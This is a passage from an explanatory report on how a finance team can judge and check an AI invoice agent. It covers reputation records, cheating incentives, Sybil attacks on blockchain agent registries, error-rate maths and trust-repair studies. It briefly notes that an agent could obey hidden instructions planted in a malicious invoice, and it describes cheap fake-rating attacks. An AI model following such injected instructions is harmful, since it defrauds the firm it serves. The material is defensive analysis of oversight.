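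They would therefore rely on limits set in advance. A cryptographic link would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so any change to its model, prompt, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. Software would compare the agent's actions with what its operator said the agent would do, and restrict or stop the agent if they didn't match. Sam already works under one such limit, because its account can't release payments however good its record is.

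Limits and records serve different purposes, though. A spending cap limits how much a bad agent can cost the firm, but it doesn't show which of two agents reads credit notes more accurately. Resetting an agent's reputation after every change makes sense only if it was useful beforehand.

### Rating the operator and the version separately

One reply to Hu and colleagues is to separate the two jobs of reputation. A record of one fixed version of an agent would provide the information, and a rating of its operator would provide the penalty. The penalty doesn't have to affect Sam if losing a customer hurts the company that runs Sam.

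Much of the argument is then unconvincing. A fixed version that misread 2 of 50 invoices is likely to misread some of the next 50 similar ones, even if it has no stable character and can't learn from punishment. Hu and colleagues themselves describe RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated agents that worked when identities and configurations stayed the same and nobody tried to manipulate it.

They also accept that penalising the operator works today, when most agents run on services operated by an identifiable company. They worry about longer chains, where one agent hires another and the human at the end has little control over what happens, and about agents that nobody owns. The finance team should be wary of agents like these, but Sam is not one of them, because Sam's label names both the operator and Maria Chen.

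One weakness of this reply is that, as with credentials, the team may have to take someone's word that the version hasn't changed. Another is that it is unclear whether memory should count as part of the version. If it does, Sam becomes a new version after every invoice and can never build up a record. A sensible compromise would be to count the model, instructions, tools and permissions, but not Sam's ordinary notes about suppliers.

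An operator's rating can also hide a bad agent. A company with 19 excellent agents and one terrible one may have a good average, even though some customers will get the terrible one. A company can whitewash its record too, by closing and reopening under another name, although that takes more time and money than creating a new account.

Even if an agent's version never changes, a long track record covers only the situations the agent has met. Sam might process 2,000 legitimate invoices correctly and then follow hidden instructions in the first malicious one.

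### When does cheating pay?

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) uses an economic model to study how reputation penalizes cheating. An agent's reputation score and the depth of its track record both bring in business. In each period, the agent can either work honestly, choosing how much effort to put in and collecting a fee, or cheat once, keep part of the money clients have entrusted to it, and start again from a worse position.

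The person or company that controls the agent can make this choice, so the model applies even if the software isn't greedy and Hu and colleagues are right that agents can't feel a penalty.

A simplified case shows the main trade-off. Suppose an agent earns its operator 100 a month, and the operator values income next month at 95% of the same income today (a discount factor of 0.95). Staying honest forever is worth:

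100 + 95 + 90.25 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 2,000

If clients would never return after being cheated, the operator would need to gain more than 2,000 to make cheating worthwhile. But suppose the operator can bring the agent back under a new name and loses only six months of income, including the month in which it cheats. The loss is then:

2,000 × (1 − 0.95⁶) ≈ 530

An operator profits from cheating now if the gain is more than about 530, which is the loss over six months of rebuilding. If rebuilding takes only one month, the loss is 100, so any gain above 100 is enough. If clients noticed only half of all cheating, and the operator lost nothing when they didn't notice, the expected loss over six months would fall to about 265.

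The lost months are the dues that Friedman and Resnick described. A marketplace where newcomers wait six months for a decent income deters cheats better than one where they wait a month, but every honest newcomer has to wait six months too.

Gatta and colleagues add that a better reputation can make cheating more tempting. Suppose the agent earns its 100 a month by charging 1% on 10,000 of clients' money. If it could take 30% of that money by cheating, it would gain 3,000, compared with 2,000 from a lifetime of honest fees. If its reputation grows until it handles ten times as much, the figures become 30,000 and 20,000, and the advantage of cheating grows from 1,000 to 10,000. If it could take only 10%, the same growth would strengthen the case for honesty. In the simplest version of the model, growth makes cheating more tempting when the share the agent could take exceeds the fee rate divided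 by one minus the discount factor, which here is 1% ÷ 0.05, or 20%.

They also find that making a cheat start again from nothing generally deters cheating better than letting it continue under a damaged name, because that name still has some value. So a platform shouldn't let a long history outweigh a recent fraud.

Another deterrent is a deposit that the operator forfeits for cheating. A deposit of 500 would raise the threshold in the six-month case from about 530 to 1,030. But the operator can't use that money for anything else while it is held, which makes honest work less profitable. In the model, honest agents respond by putting in less effort. Gatta and colleagues therefore suggest a deposit just large enough to prevent cheating.

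The paper contains no data on real agents, and it uses averages, which leave out the luck in individual ratings. It is mainly useful for showing which facts matter, such as how much an agent could steal and how quickly its operator could start again. Sam prepares payments but can't release them, so its operator has little to gain from a single theft, however good Sam's reputation becomes.

### Ratings in an open registry

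ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent or rate someone else's, and no company is in charge. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 agents had identities in blockchain markets by October 2026.

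Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, covering about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings. They looked for Sybil attacks, in which someone uses many false identities to distort ratings. A new account needs a little currency before it can post a rating, so they flagged groups of reviewers whose first funds came from the same source.

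| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most reviewers on Ethereum were suspicious, but they gave fewer than half of the ratings, so most agents there still had some ratings after the suspicious reviewers' ratings were removed. On the other two blockchains, most rated agents had none left. The BNB figures are also based on only 76 reviewers.

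Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, since a company might set up accounts for many independent customers. Zhang and colleagues more cautiously call the flagged groups "candidate coordinated campaigns". But Xiong and colleagues also found groups that worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

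Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the flagged activity may therefore have been an attempt to fill the registry with data rather than to promote particular agents.

The ratings would be hard to use even if everyone were honest. The standard has no common scale, so one reviewer might enter a mark out of 5, another one out of 100, and a third an agent's revenue in dollars. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Only 3% to 15% of registered agents had a valid description and listed a service someone could use.

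Ratings are also easy to manipulate. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, with almost no limit on the numbers reviewers can enter. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

The Bayesian score described above would prevent this attack, because each rating counts as at most one good or bad job. It would not stop someone with many accounts. An agent with 2 good jobs and 8 bad ones scores 3/12, or 0.25. Adding 100 fake good ratings would raise its score to 103/112, or 0.92, and would cost about 27 cents on Base.

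Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry require evidence of a real transaction, use a median instead of an average, and limit how much each reviewer can affect a score. They would group reviewers by funding source when applying that limit, so that a thousand accounts with one owner count as one reviewer.

Zhang and colleagues instead propose limiting how much money people can put at risk by relying on ratings. In their design, participants decide how much money to trust particular others with, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these commitments covers it. If honest participants have extended a total of 20 dollars of trust to members of a fraudulent group, the group can invent 10,000 more members who all vouch for each other, but honest participants still can't have more than 20 dollars at risk with it at any one time. A negative report permanently uses up some of that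 trust. The researchers tested a prototype on Ethereum data and simulated attacks, but not yet against real fraudsters.

### How freelance platforms treat agents

Freelance platforms fall between an open registry and a private firm. They can check identities, they usually know that a payment took place, and they can ban people.

It is not clear that any large freelance platform now gives AI agents profiles and client ratings like those of human freelancers. The clearest public information comes from Upwork (2025), a large marketplace, which announced the first results of its index of agent performance in November 2025. The index tests agents on more than 300 real client projects, using marking criteria written by expert freelancers. Upwork chose simple, well-defined projects, most with budgets of $10 to $200. Such jobs made up less than 6% of the value of work on the platform.

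A test like this avoids some of the problems with ratings. All the agents get comparable work, and nobody has to worry about a freelancer's feelings or fake customers. But its results apply only to the versions that Upwork tested, and agents have improved a great deal since then. It also doesn't show how an agent deals with a client who changes their mind halfway through a job.

Agents have also entered the marketplace as part of the platform itself. According to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, Upwork turned its own assistant, Uma, into a "work agent" in July 2025. Uma writes job posts, interviews applicants and reviews proposals. It doesn't compete with freelancers for ratings, but it could influence which of them get work.

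CDO Magazine's *AI Agents Are Posting Job Ads on Upwork* (2026) reports that Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, had seen small numbers of outside agents trying to hire people as clients, without much success. A freelancer who gets such an offer would want to know who will pay and whether they have paid others before, so the client's rating should belong to the person or firm behind the agent.

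Ordinary profiles may already include work by agents. A designer with 200 five-star reviews might have earned the first 150 alone and the rest with an agent's help. The client can't tell which reviews describe the service they would be buying. This is a milder version of the problem with rented accounts.

### Why a firm's own records are different

The finance team's record of Sam avoids most of the problems of the open registries. Only employees can add to it, and every entry concerns an actual invoice, so a stranger can't invent 500 colleagues to praise Sam. The team also decides what counts as a good job, and it can record which version of Sam did each job if the operator reports changes honestly.

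People inside a firm can still inflate a record. If Maria chose Sam and argued for the budget, her staff may hesitate to report Sam's mistakes to her. Others may correct a wrong supplier code themselves because this is quicker than filling in a form. Either way, Sam's record would show fewer errors than Sam made. The team can reduce the problem by automatically counting corrections in the accounting system and by having someone check a sample of invoices without knowing how colleagues rated them.

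Firms can also whitewash by accident. Suppose Sam has a bad quarter, and the operator relaunches it as "Alex Reed" with a new picture but the same model and instructions. Colleagues might disregard Sam's record even though it still applies. The opposite mistake is to keep the name and score after changing everything else. The record should therefore follow the agent's configuration rather than its name.

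A good internal record may be less useful to another firm, whose Sam may be set up differently. If a retailer asks the finance team for a reference, the team should state which version of Sam it used, what kinds of invoices Sam handled, how many of those invoices were checked by people, and what the serious errors were. The team should also disclose any discount or payment it receives from the operator for recommending Sam.

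## How much should a team rely on an agent, and when should it check?

A team should check an agent's work when the harm a check is likely to prevent outweighs the time it takes. The team might check every one of Sam Reed's ordinary invoices for about a month and then, if there were no mistakes, check a random sample. It should check every change to a supplier's bank details, however good Sam's record is. People miss many of an AI's mistakes even when they are looking for them, and several aids that researchers have tried make people follow an AI more often without making them better at noticing when it is wrong.

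### Matching trust to the task

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept relying on its automated navigation system after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills didn't trust automated controllers enough to use them, so they lost the benefits.

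Trust can match an agent's average reliability and still be wrong for every task. Suppose Sam makes errors on 1% of domestic bills and 10% of credit notes, and a tenth of the documents are credit notes, so the overall error rate is about 2%. An approver who assumes a 2% risk of error on every document will spend too long on the bills and too little time on the credit notes. Lee and See's idea of specificity also covers time, so trust should change when an update changes what the system can do.

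They also describe three kinds of information that trust can rest on: how well the system has performed, how it works and what its designers built it for. Trust that rests on only one of these can be volatile. An approver who knows that Sam was designed for domestic bills has a reason to check the first foreign one, even though Sam has no record of mistakes on foreign bills.

Choosing a naturally sceptical person to approve an agent's work may not help. Lee and See cite a study of automation with constant reliability in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

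### When a check pays for itself

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four things: the agent's error rate, the loss from an error, the share of errors that a check catches, and the cost of the check. Checking pays when:

error rate × loss × share caught > cost of a check

Suppose an average error costs the firm $400, the approver catches 80% of errors, and each check takes $5 worth of the approver's time. The break-even error rate is:

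5 ÷ (400 × 0.8) = 0.0156, or about 1.6%

Checking all 200 of Sam's invoices costs $1,000 a month. If Sam's error rate is 3%, there will be about six errors, and checking will save about $1,920. If the rate is 1%, checking will save only about $640, which is less than the $1,000 it costs.

These figures are invented, and the 80% may be optimistic. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that people who saw an AI's wrong answer to a difficult puzzle rejected it and found the right one only 16% to 48% of the time, depending on the puzzle and what else they saw. Comparing an invoice with a purchase order is easier, but the managers who reviewed documents for Wiles and colleagues also missed most of the planted errors. In some firms, they missed more when the author was an "AI employee".

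If Sam's approver catches only 40% of errors, the break-even rate rises to 3.1%. Following the rule would then mean less checking, because each check achieves less. Improving the check would usually be better. An automatic comparison with the purchase order that costs 10 cents and catches half of the errors would pay for itself at an error rate of only 0.05%.

The cost of a check should also include false alarms. If an approver holds back a correct invoice and the firm pays a late fee, that check costs more than $5.

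### How many clean checks are enough?

The team doesn't know Sam's true error rate and has to estimate it from invoices that someone has checked. If the rate is p and errors are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no errors in n invoices is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean checks, the team can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3%. To be as confident that it is below 1.6%, the team needs about 190 clean checks, or nearly a month of Sam's work. It can then check a sample instead of everything.

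The number depends heavily on what an error costs. The table keeps the $5 check that catches 80% of errors.

| Loss per error | Break-even error rate | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 31% | 8 |
| $400 | 1.6% | About 190 |
| $5,000 | 0.125% | About 2,400 |
| $200,000 | 0.003% | About 96,000 |

Anthropic, which sells AI agents, advises teams to give an agent more freedom on one kind of task at a time, after it has handled that kind of task well "several times in a row". This is reasonable when mistakes are cheap and easy to undo. But five good results in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 45%, so they would be a very weak reason not to check for Sam's $400 mistakes.

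The Bayesian score used earlier for track records would put Sam's error rate at only 0.5% after 190 clean checks. A team that relied on this best guess alone could stop full checking after about 60, so the figure of 190 is cautious in this respect. Waiting longer makes sense if the team would rather do some unnecessary checks than stop too early.

In another way, 190 is too low, because it was calculated as if the checks behind the estimate find every error. If they miss one in five, the team needs about 240. A second person could recheck some of the invoices in the first month to find out how many errors the first approver misses.

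If the team finds one error, it would need about 300 checks in total to reach the same bound, including those already done. Each kind of work needs its own count, so if Sam handles 20 credit notes a month, reaching 190 checks will take more than nine months.

Once the team moves to sampling, it might check 20 random invoices a month at a cost of $100. If Sam's error rate then rose to 5%, an approver who catches 80% of errors would have about a 56% chance of noticing at least one error in the first month, and about 80% within two months. Sam would be making about ten errors a month, most of them on invoices that nobody checked. The team would find the problem sooner with a larger sample.

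### What a clean record can't cover

The calculation assumes that the next invoices will resemble the old ones and that the same agent will process them. A new model, tool or set of instructions weakens both assumptions. After an update, the team could count each old check as a fifth of a new one, the same discount it applied to Sam's track record. Its 190 checks would then count as 38, and the upper bound would rise from 1.6% to about 8%. The team would need about 150 more clean checks to return to sampling.

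If the firm starts buying from Brazil, Sam's record on American invoices provides little evidence about how well Sam will read invoices in Portuguese, even if Sam hasn't changed. Similar documents also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because 190 invoices from three suppliers who use the same template are hardly 190 independent tests. Sam could read all of them correctly and then misread every invoice from a fourth supplier.

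The team can't gather enough of this kind of evidence to judge the risk of rare, expensive mistakes. At 200 invoices a month, it would need 40 years to collect the 96,000 clean checks in the last row of the table. The team should keep checking anything that could cause a loss of this size, or remove Sam's ability to cause one.

Deliberate attacks don't have a stable error rate. If a fraudster learns that nobody checks invoices under $500, the next forged invoice will be for $490, and it will succeed because good experience with small invoices led the team to leave them unchecked. Random sampling makes it harder to predict which invoices will be checked. It can still miss a single forgery, so the team should continue to confirm new bank details by calling suppliers on a known number.

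### Do confidence scores and explanations help?

An approver could save time if Sam flagged the invoices it was unsure about or explained its decisions. Experiments on both ideas have had very mixed results.

In one of three studies by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles and could revise their answer after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation did not raise it further (48.8%). The explanation did raise their confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

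Another 100 people solved similar puzzles either alone or with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who also saw a written explanation from the AI recovered from 16.2% of its errors, while those who saw its probability for each possible answer recovered from 37.5%. With 20 people in each group, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance and may be due to chance.

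The results were different for questions from the American law school admission test. Among 80 participants, those who saw the AI's explanation answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer and 47.0% for those who saw probabilities. The explanation group also recovered from more of the AI's errors and was the only group to do better than the AI would have done alone. The explanation may have helped because readers could test each step of a verbal argument against the question, which is difficult with a description of abstract shapes.

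By the same reasoning, an approver would learn more from "the total matches line 4 of purchase order 118" than from a fluent paragraph about Sam's careful review, because the approver can check the purchase order. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that references can also mislead, since people may trust an answer more because it cites a source, even when the source gives it little support.

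Showing people more of an AI's workings can have a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice based on photographs and technical specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. The researchers chose cars so that the advice was 75% accurate whether or not the two sources agreed, which meant agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. People still followed the advice more when they saw agreement, and seeing disagreement didn't change their decisions.

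Written explanations made decisions more accurate in that experiment. But when an AI is right three times out of four, people can become more accurate just by following it more often, including when it is wrong, so researchers need to count separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice.

Other aids have failed too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people answered questions with a permanent warning about relying on AI, with uncertain words highlighted, or with advice that only implied the answer. Each aid reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but people generally did not get better at deciding when to rely on the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), neither the type of explanation nor its absence affected people's confidence or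 how much they said they relied on the AI.

A firm should therefore test an aid before paying for it. It could plant errors in a few dozen old invoices, then compare how many errors approvers catch and how many correct invoices they reject, with and without Sam's confidence scores.

### Learning when to step in

People can learn from experience which agents to rely on, if they find out quickly who was right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. For some questions, a team could let its agents answer on their own or mute an agent for the rest of the game. Muting an agent is similar to withdrawing Sam's permission to work unchecked.

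Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than the researchers estimate they would have scored by leaving them active. They achieved 79% of the greatest possible gain. But only 9% of decisions to mute came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, when the agent might already have lost points. When teams muted an agent too early, they were almost ten questions early on average, in a round of twenty.

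On other questions, the players agreed on an answer and then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two agents. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, up from 42.8% for their first answers. A randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. Confidence scores were little help when the players and agents disagreed. The players did better with explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question, which are easy to check.

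Agreement could be dangerous here too. When one agent repeated the players' own wrong answer and the other gave a correct one, the players failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. An approver who forms an opinion after glancing at an invoice may be similarly hard to persuade once Sam agrees.

When the two agents disagreed, players picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end, about two hours later. But quiz players learn the correct answer almost immediately, while the finance team may not hear about a wrong payment for six weeks. Planting errors and telling approvers right away whether they caught them would give them some of the same practice.

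*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes giving part of this learning to an algorithm. A contextual bandit repeatedly chooses among options, using information about each case, and learns from the reward that follows. In the finance team, its inputs would be the supplier, the amount, and the account codes that Sam and the approver each chose. It would estimate the best code, flag any choice that differed from it, and update its estimates once the outcome was known.

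The method measures poor calibration as lost reward:

calibration distance = best possible reward − reward the team earned

If a team codes 100 invoices and earns one point for each correct one, a score of 92 puts it at a distance of 8 from a perfect score. That distance includes any invoices that Sam and the approver both got wrong, where trusting either one would not have helped, so it reflects ability as well as calibration.

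Henrique and Santos tested three versions of the algorithm on data from earlier experiments on speed dating, the risk that released defendants would break the terms of their release, and the diagnosis of bowel growths. They report that rewards rose by 10% to 38%. In the medical data, 21 doctors using an AI had scored 5,979 points out of a possible 8,619. One version of the algorithm would have scored 7,858, but another would have scored only 4,380. No version was best on all three sets of data, so a firm that picked the wrong one could do worse than if it had not used the algorithm.

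None of the people in those experiments saw the algorithm's recommendations, and real approvers might ignore them or follow them blindly. The method also needs prompt and accurate feedback on each decision. If the finance team learns the truth only about the invoices it checks, the algorithm will learn little about the rest.

Training people may be simpler. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports two pilot studies in which some players received early guidance on using an AI's help in a design task, while others learned at their own pace. Guided players worked with the AI much more effectively as a team, but their designs were no better. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same improvement in teamwork in a logistics task, and this time guided teams also tended to score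 higher. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) examines whether people can efficiently learn general skills for working with agents.

Training can improve teamwork with an agent without improving results, so firms that judge training by how smoothly people use the agent afterwards may be misled. An approver who has learned to work comfortably with Sam may still miss the same errors as before. Training for approvers should include cases where Sam is wrong, and the firm should measure how many of these the approvers catch.

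### After a mistake

Sam eventually treats a credit note as a bill and prepares a payment to a supplier who owes the firm money, and nobody notices until the money has gone. Colleagues might stop relying on Sam altogether, or they might accept a polite apology and carry on as before, but neither response takes account of what went wrong.

Much of the research on repairing trust concerns robots. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises experiments which found that a robot can restore trust better by apologising and accepting blame than by denying fault, and that a denial is sometimes worse than no response. According to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), specific explanations work better than general acknowledgements. Robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking permission also regained more trust than those that waited for approval. This would be risky for an agent that handles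 money, because its correction could also be wrong.

If a robot promises to improve and then fails again, people lose more trust than if it had said nothing. Promises and the other verbal repairs all become less effective as failures accumulate.

Trust may only partly recover after an agent makes an error. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that apologies, denials, promises and explanations had mixed results and did not return trust to its earlier level. It also cites a study in which the most effective explanation blamed outside factors. This should make a firm cautious, because the company that runs Sam has an incentive to blame a supplier's blurry scan whether or not the scan caused the error.

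*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that users generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the mistake to routine or sympathetic ones. When the chatbot had invented information, though, they disagreed about what kind of apology was appropriate. The study measured which apologies people liked, but a well-liked apology could easily lead them to rely on an agent that is still making the same mistake.

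An apology from an AI agent can be "cheap talk", as *From Apology to Action* (2026) points out, because nothing commits the agent to behave differently afterwards. The messages tested in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) illustrate what a more useful response might contain. In one, the robot apologised and promised not to repeat the mistake. In another, it explained that a smudge on its cameras had caused a wrong delivery and that a staff member had cleaned the lens, which someone can check by inspecting it.

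Sam might similarly report that it overlooked the minus sign on one supplier's credit notes. This explanation could be wrong, so the team should test it by running that supplier's old credit notes through Sam again. If the operator changes Sam's instructions, the team should restart its count of clean checks for credit notes. It can keep the record for domestic bills if a test on old bills shows the change did not affect them.

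The team also has to blame the right agent. If a separate agent read the scanned page and dropped the minus sign, restricting Sam would not fix the problem. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human–AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) uses a game to study how people assign responsibility when several AI agents are involved and the outcome comes later, as it usually does with payments.

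### Enough trust for the job

Restoring trust to its old level may be the wrong aim, especially if that level was too high. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that a team needs only enough trust for the task at hand, and that this amount changes with the situation. They call this "satisficing" trust, after the term for settling for what is good enough.

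A team that trusts an agent too little for a task can try to build more trust, or it can change the task to require less by giving people more control. If the agent is poorly suited to the job, the team should deliberately lower its trust in the agent. After the credit-note mistake, Maria could have a person prepare all credit notes while Sam continues with domestic bills. The invoices could then go out on time without anyone having to trust Sam more.

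Webb and Hunt write about robots in dangerous settings such as search and rescue, and they have not yet tested their proposed framework as a whole. Some of the signals they would use to estimate trust, such as eye movements or how closely people and robots move together, would be useless or intrusive in a finance team. Aiming for "enough" trust is also risky, because a team with a deadline in an hour may decide that it trusts almost any agent enough. The level of trust that gets the work done is safe only if the agent's error rate justifies it, so the team still needs the checking rule.

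### Measuring trust by what people check

One sign of how much people rely on an agent is how often they spend time or money checking its work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses this idea to measure how AI agents treat one another. In the game, four agents each know one part of a password, and the group escapes only if one of them submits all four parts correctly. An agent can pay a coin to work out another agent's part for itself. The game eliminates any agent that submits a wrong password, but if no agent submits a password, it eliminates one at random.

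Three of the agents ran on the AI model under test, and the fourth followed a script that made it reliable or unreliable. Trust was measured as the difference between how often a model checked when it could remember earlier games and how often it checked when it couldn't, because some models check a lot regardless of their experience.

With a reliable partner, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. Their checking rose again after a failure, and trust returned more slowly than it had first grown. Two failures in a row had a more lasting effect than two failures far apart. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its later checks at the scripted partner after consecutive failures, but only 24% after failures far apart. Some models mainly checked the partner that had failed, while others checked the whole group more.

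More checking was not always safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and scored the worst, and 99% of its eliminations happened because no agent had submitted a password. This result depends on the game's rules, which penalize delay severely, whereas in real work a late invoice usually costs much less than a payment to a thief.

The findings don't transfer directly to people. The models carried a written summary from one game to the next, so two failures in a row may have produced a simpler summary ("this partner is unreliable") than two scattered ones. Human approvers remember differently, get tired, worry about blame and may not want to offend the manager who chose the agent. Nobody can erase an approver's memory to measure how much they would check without it. The experiment also used simple arithmetic, only five to ten runs for each condition with memory, and models that newer ones have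 since replaced.

The finance team could still use the method by recording how often approvers open the original invoice before approving Sam's work. It could record this separately for bills and credit notes, then compare it with the errors a second reviewer finds. If approvers open fewer and fewer credit notes while Sam keeps misreading one in ten, they are relying on Sam too much.
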